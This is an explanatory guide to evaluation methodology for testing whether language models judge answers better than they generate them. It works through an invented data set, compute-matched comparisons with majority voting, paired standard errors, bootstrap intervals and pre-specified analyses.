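Before applying any controls, a researcher has to decide whether the comparison is meant to test if judging adds information or if it is the stronger ability. Judging adds information if it does better than choosing at random among the model's answers. It is the stronger ability only if it beats generation on a common scale, which is a much harder test. The same data can show that judging adds information without showing which ability is stronger.

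### The procedure in order

1. *State the question.* Write down which of the two claims is being tested and which score will decide it.
2. *Fix the problems.* Use one set for both scores, preferably newer than the model's training data. Keep separate problems for developing prompts.
3. *Sample answers.* Collect at least two per problem. Allow as much reasoning here as for the verdicts, and use the same temperature.
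4. *Grade.* Mark every answer with both rules and a language model, settle disagreements by hand, and audit some of the agreements.
5. *Build the candidates.* Take wrong answers from the source that matches the question, and check that they are wrong.
6. *Collect verdicts.* Use a new conversation that contains no trace of the reference answer. Randomise the order of paired answers, and ask about single answers in both directions ("correct?" and "incorrect?").
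7. *Score.* Report generation accuracy, the acceptance and rejection rates, the share of mixed pools, and what a guesser would get.
8. *Test.* Calculate the uncertainty of the gap from whole problems, not from single verdicts.

All of these steps help, but each question has a control without which the result can't answer it:

| Question | Indispensable control | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
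| Does judging add information about the model's own answers? | The model's own samples, compared within each problem | A judge that only recognises hard problems looks informative |
| Is judging the stronger ability? | A rule for chance, and wrong answers of realistic difficulty | Lucky guesses and easy rejections count as skill |
| Can people use the model to check claims? | Errors that people might believe, at a realistic base rate | The score reflects absurd claims that nobody would make |
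| Which model is the best judge? | The same candidates for every judge, as in the generator-by-judge grid | Stronger models face subtler errors and look worse |
| Is judging worth its cost? | A rival method with the same computation | Extra computation looks like good judgment |

### An invented data set

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 new mathematics problems with short answers. A model answers each problem twice, and a rule-based grader marks 1,000 of the 2,000 answers correct, so generation accuracy is 50%. The researcher then shows the model two candidate answers for each problem, one at a time. The correct one is the reference answer, and the wrong one is the reference answer to another randomly chosen problem. The model accepts 80% of the correct candidates and rejects 84% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 82%, and the gap is +32 points.

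A second grader and some manual checks show that 80 of the answers marked wrong are correct, which raises generation accuracy to 54%. The judging score stays the same because the labels of those candidates did not depend on the grader.

Next, the researcher has the model judge its own 2,000 answers, of which 1,080 are now marked correct and 920 wrong. It still accepts 80% of the correct ones but rejects only 50% of the wrong ones, so balanced accuracy falls to 65%. This is 30% on a scale rescaled so that guessing scores zero.

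Finally, the model sees its two answers to each problem together, in a random order, and picks one. Both answers are correct for 390 problems and both are wrong for 310. In the other 300 pairs, exactly one answer is correct, and the model picks it 204 times, or 68%, compared with 50% for random choice. Its selected answers are therefore correct on 594 of the 1,000 problems.

| Version of the comparison | Generation | Judging | Gap |
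|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong answers, original marks | 50% | 82% | +32 |
| Random wrong answers, corrected marks | 54% | 82% | +28 |
| The model's own errors | 54% | 65% | +11 |
| The model's own errors, rescaled for chance | 54% | 30% | −24 |
| Selection from the model's own pairs | 54% | 59.4% | +5.4 |

The 5.4 points are also 30% (the share of mixed pairs) times the judge's 18-point advantage over random choice in them.

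### Why the judge helps even if judging isn't stronger

Rejecting 50% of the wrong answers is better than guessing, since a guesser that accepted 80% of the answers would reject only 20% of the wrong ones. The model accepts 66% of the answers, and 65% of those are correct, compared with 54% of all the answers. Part of that improvement could come from dropping answers to hard problems, but the selection result shows that this isn't the whole explanation, because both answers in a pair belong to the same problem and the judge still picks the correct one more often than not.

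The claim that judging is the stronger ability began with a gap of +32 points. Wrongly marked answers and easy wrong candidates account for 21 of those points, which leaves +11. Rescaling for chance turns the +11 into −24, but this doesn't prove that generation is stronger, because the result depends on how the researcher corrects for chance. The data therefore don't settle which ability is stronger, though they do show that the judge is useful for choosing between this model's answers, at least if we ignore the computation it uses.

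### Equal computation

Judging takes computation. In the invented case, the model wrote two answers and one comparison. If the comparison is as long as an answer, the model could have used the same computation to write three answers and take a majority vote.

Whether the vote would beat the judge depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed. Suppose the model always solves 24% of the problems, never solves 16%, and has an even chance on the other 60%, which fits the figures above. If its wrong answers to a problem are all different, a vote over three answers scores 61.5%, about 2 points more than the judge, so the judge is a poor use of computation even though it adds information. If its wrong answers to a problem are all the same, the vote scores 54%, 5.4 points less than the judge.

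Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made this comparison with real models. They count the cost of $S$ solutions with $V$ written verdicts on each as

$$C(S,V)=S(1+\lambda V),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution. A majority vote has no verdicts, so it costs $S$. In their main test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A version of the same model, trained on verdicts by GPT-4o, then judged each solution up to 32 times, and the solution with the best average verdict won.

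When only the number of solutions was counted, the judge looked efficient because it matched the vote with a quarter as many. But its verdicts could be twice as long as a solution ($\lambda=2$), so each solution with 32 verdicts took as much computation as 65 solutions alone. Even with a quarter of the solutions, the judge therefore used about 16 times as much computation as the vote. Across the numbers of verdicts tested, the judge first matched the vote at 8 times the computation.

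| Model and test | Computation needed to match the vote | Reported gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge, MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained judge, MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge, MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge, AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost double at 256× |

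The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions on MATH, so a judge could eventually overtake it. Some of the gains are too small to rely on, such as the 2.5% on AIME 2025, which is less than one problem. The compute multiples are more convincing because the vote was ahead at low compute budgets for every model and test.

Singhi and colleagues also found that the judge needed up to 16 times less computation after training than with prompting alone. These figures therefore depend on the judge, and a newer one may overtake the vote much sooner. A fair comparison also has to divide the judge's budget sensibly between solutions and verdicts. For Llama-3.1-8B with a compute budget $C$, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of verdicts per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore had about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times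 as many verdicts per solution.

A comparison of ability should allow the same amount of computation for one answer as for one verdict. The trained judges in this study could write 2,048 tokens per verdict, while the generator could write 1,024 per solution. Those limits are fine for a study of total computation that counts every token, but they would favour judging in a comparison of ability.

### Can the judge solve the problem itself?

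A judge that checks answers by solving the problem again should do well on the problems it can solve and badly on the rest. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it can answer the question.

To check this in the invented data set, the researcher has the model attempt each problem a third time and splits the verdicts by the result:

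| Third attempt | Own correct answers accepted | Own wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 663 of 780 (85%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 77.5% |
| Wrong | 201 of 300 (67%) | 250 of 620 (40%) | 54% |

This judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones comes almost entirely from problems it solves when it tries again. If balanced accuracy had been 75% in both rows, the model could have checked answers it couldn't reliably find. The third attempt has to be separate from the two the model judges. Otherwise the split would sort the candidates by whether they are correct, and one row would have no wrong answers. A single attempt is also a noisy measure of what the model can solve, so several would give a cleaner split.

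Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, compared solving and judging on the same questions. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept those with at least one correct and one wrong answer, and made a pair from each. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because one model wrote both answers, style gives little away. The judge saw each pair in both orders. The table shows the share of questions that each model solved, then the share of pairs that it judged correctly:

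| Model | All questions | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 67.9% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% |

(The paper gives Llama's mathematics solving score as 63.27%, which is impossible with 56 questions but is exactly 62 out of 98. It seems to have swapped the figures for mathematics and reasoning, and the table here swaps them back.)

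Overall judging and solving scores are close for three of the four models, and Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability is highly correlated with solving ability. But every model scored higher at judging in mathematics and at solving in coding, so the small overall gaps are partly the result of opposite gaps canceling out. The coding result may also depend on the models' age. OpenAI's o3-mini, a later reasoning model, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly at high effort, so its solving score can't have been higher than its judging score.

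The size of these gaps depends on the scoring rule, because a judge generally got credit only if it favoured the correct answer in both orders. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing, but random guessing would score 25% under this rule. If GPT-4o either recognises the correct answer or guesses independently in each order, averaging the two orders would raise its score from 56.6% to 71% and its gap from +2 to +16 points.

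Similar totals also don't show that a model judges correctly on the same questions that it solves. Checking this requires splitting the results by question, as in the invented case. The split is worth making at several levels of difficulty, because Zhou and colleagues found that the link between solving and judging changes with difficulty. On easy problems, a judge's solving ability made little difference. On medium problems, judging improved steadily with solving ability, while on hard ones the relationship depended on a threshold. A correlation found on one benchmark may therefore not hold on an easier or harder one.

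### Testing the gap

The two scores in a gap come from the same problems, and the test should use that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for comparing two models on shared questions, and they work equally well for one model's two tasks. The researcher subtracts the scores problem by problem and calculates the standard error from the differences $d_i$:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

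In the invented example, $d_i$ is the selected answer's score minus the average score of the pair. It is zero for the 700 problems where both answers have the same score, +0.5 when the judge picks correctly from a mixed pair, and −0.5 when it picks incorrectly. The gain is 5.4 ± 1.7 points with 95% confidence. Treating the two scores as coming from different problems would widen the margin to ± 4.0 points, because the variation in difficulty would count twice instead of cancelling.

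The same calculation gives the number of problems to collect. If 30% of pairs are mixed, the researcher needs about 190 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5.4 points, and nearly 6,000 for the same chance of detecting a gain of 1 point.

Balanced accuracy minus generation accuracy can't be calculated for each problem in this simple way, because some problems have only correct answers and others only wrong ones. The researcher can instead use the *bootstrap*, which means drawing 1,000 problems at random from the 1,000, with repeats allowed, keeping each problem's answers, marks and verdicts together, and recalculating the gap. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages but accepts it for more complicated scores like this one.

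Resampling whole problems avoids treating eight verdicts on one problem as eight independent pieces of evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because its paraphrases of a question are not independent. If several questions share a passage, the passage is the unit to resample. On DROP, a reading test with shared passages, Miller found that accounting for them raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

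Sampling more answers per question reduces the noise. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because doing so can change the score itself. The same problem affects studies that sample answers but take the judge's most probable verdict. Suppose the chance of a correct verdict is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Sampled verdicts are then right 67% of the time on average. At a temperature of zero, the judge is right whenever that chance is above 1/2, which is 75% of the time. The judging score rises by 8 points even though the model's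 probabilities haven't changed.

The pipeline also needs a test. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples of the same model. To test a gap between generating and judging, the researcher can compare the model's first answers with its second ones, and can replace the judge's choices with random ones. The interval for each difference should include zero.

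#### Controls that change each other's effect

It is tempting to list how many points each control removes, but the amounts depend on the other controls. These are the gaps in the invented case after regrading:

| Wrong candidates | Raw gap | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to other problems | +28 | +10 |
| The model's own errors | +11 | −24 |

Judging stays ahead of generation when either control is applied alone, but falls behind when both are applied. Rescaling removes 18 points with the easy candidates and 35 with the hard ones.

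The remedy is to run the important combinations on the same problems and report all of them. This can take a lot of data. If the four cells of a two-by-two design are equally noisy and independent, the difference between two effects has twice the standard error of an average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many problems. Most studies can do this for two or three controls at most, and the choice of wrong candidates should usually be one of them.

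#### Fixing the analysis in advance

The invented data set has now produced gaps of +32, +28, +11, +10, −24 and +5.4 points, all correctly calculated. A researcher who chooses among them after seeing the results can support almost any claim. Before collecting verdicts, the researcher should write down the main score, the source of the wrong candidates, how chance and unusable outputs will be treated, and the rule for dropping problems. The researcher should also specify how small a gap would be negligible, because equivalence tests, like those in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, need that bound in advance.

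Comparing more models raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six models make 15 pairs, and even if all six had the same true gap, there would be a fair chance that at least one pair looked different at the 5% level. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) analyses six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions with a single statistical model, which gives each language model its own effect and treats questions, or groups of related ones, as random draws. Mandujano Reyes recommends accounting for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons before ranking the models. The same approach would suit a ranking by gap.

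### When a control removes the difference being studied

Adding a control can make a comparison less informative, as happens when it is restricted to the 300 mixed pairs. These pairs are the right ones for testing whether judging adds information, but each has one correct answer and one wrong one, so generation accuracy on them is exactly 50% whether the model solves 20% or 95% of all problems. Subtracting that from the judge's 68% gives 18 points, which measure the judge's advantage over random choice, not how well the model generates.

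Keeping only mixed pairs also excludes the problems where judging might outperform generation the most. The model never solves 160 of the 1,000 problems, so its own samples for them contain no correct answer. If checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with the factors of a large number, these are the problems where the difference would appear. The researcher could show the judge a correct answer, rewritten in the model's style, next to one of the model's wrong answers. If the judge picked the correct answer 80% of the time, that would show that the model can often recognise correct answers to problems it never solves.

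JudgeBench has a filter of this kind. It removes questions that GPT-4o always or never gets right, based on the reasoning that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The filter suits the benchmark's purpose of testing judges on difficult pairs, but makes it poorly suited to measuring whether GPT-4o judges better than it solves. The filter also affects the judging score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of 270 pairs that Tan and colleagues built in the same way from Claude's own answers.

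Matching on difficulty carries the same risk. If a researcher keeps only problems that are as hard to check as they are to solve, to make the tasks comparable, the matching guarantees that there will be no gap. The researcher can use the split by whether the model's third attempt was correct to explain the judging score, but not to recalculate the gap, because generation accuracy on that attempt is 100% in one row and 0% in the other.

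A reasonable rule is to control only for confounds, such as the order of the options or a grader's mistakes, and to leave in the features of the problems that make answers easier to check than to find. When it isn't clear whether something is a confound, the researcher can report the gap with and without the control, along with the number of problems the control removes.

### A checklist for reading a published gap

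- Which two scores does the gap subtract, and what would a guesser get on each?
- Do both scores come from the same problems, and could the model have seen them in training?
- Who or what graded the generated answers, and did anyone check the marks?
- Where did the wrong candidates come from, and are they the kind of error that the conclusion is about?
- Are the acceptance and rejection rates given separately? For selection, what share of the pools was mixed?
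- Did generation and judging have the same reasoning allowance and temperature? If the claim is about usefulness, did a majority vote get the same total computation?
- Does the interval treat whole problems as the unit, and did the researchers choose the main score before they saw the results?
- Which problems did the study leave out, and could the difference have been largest there?
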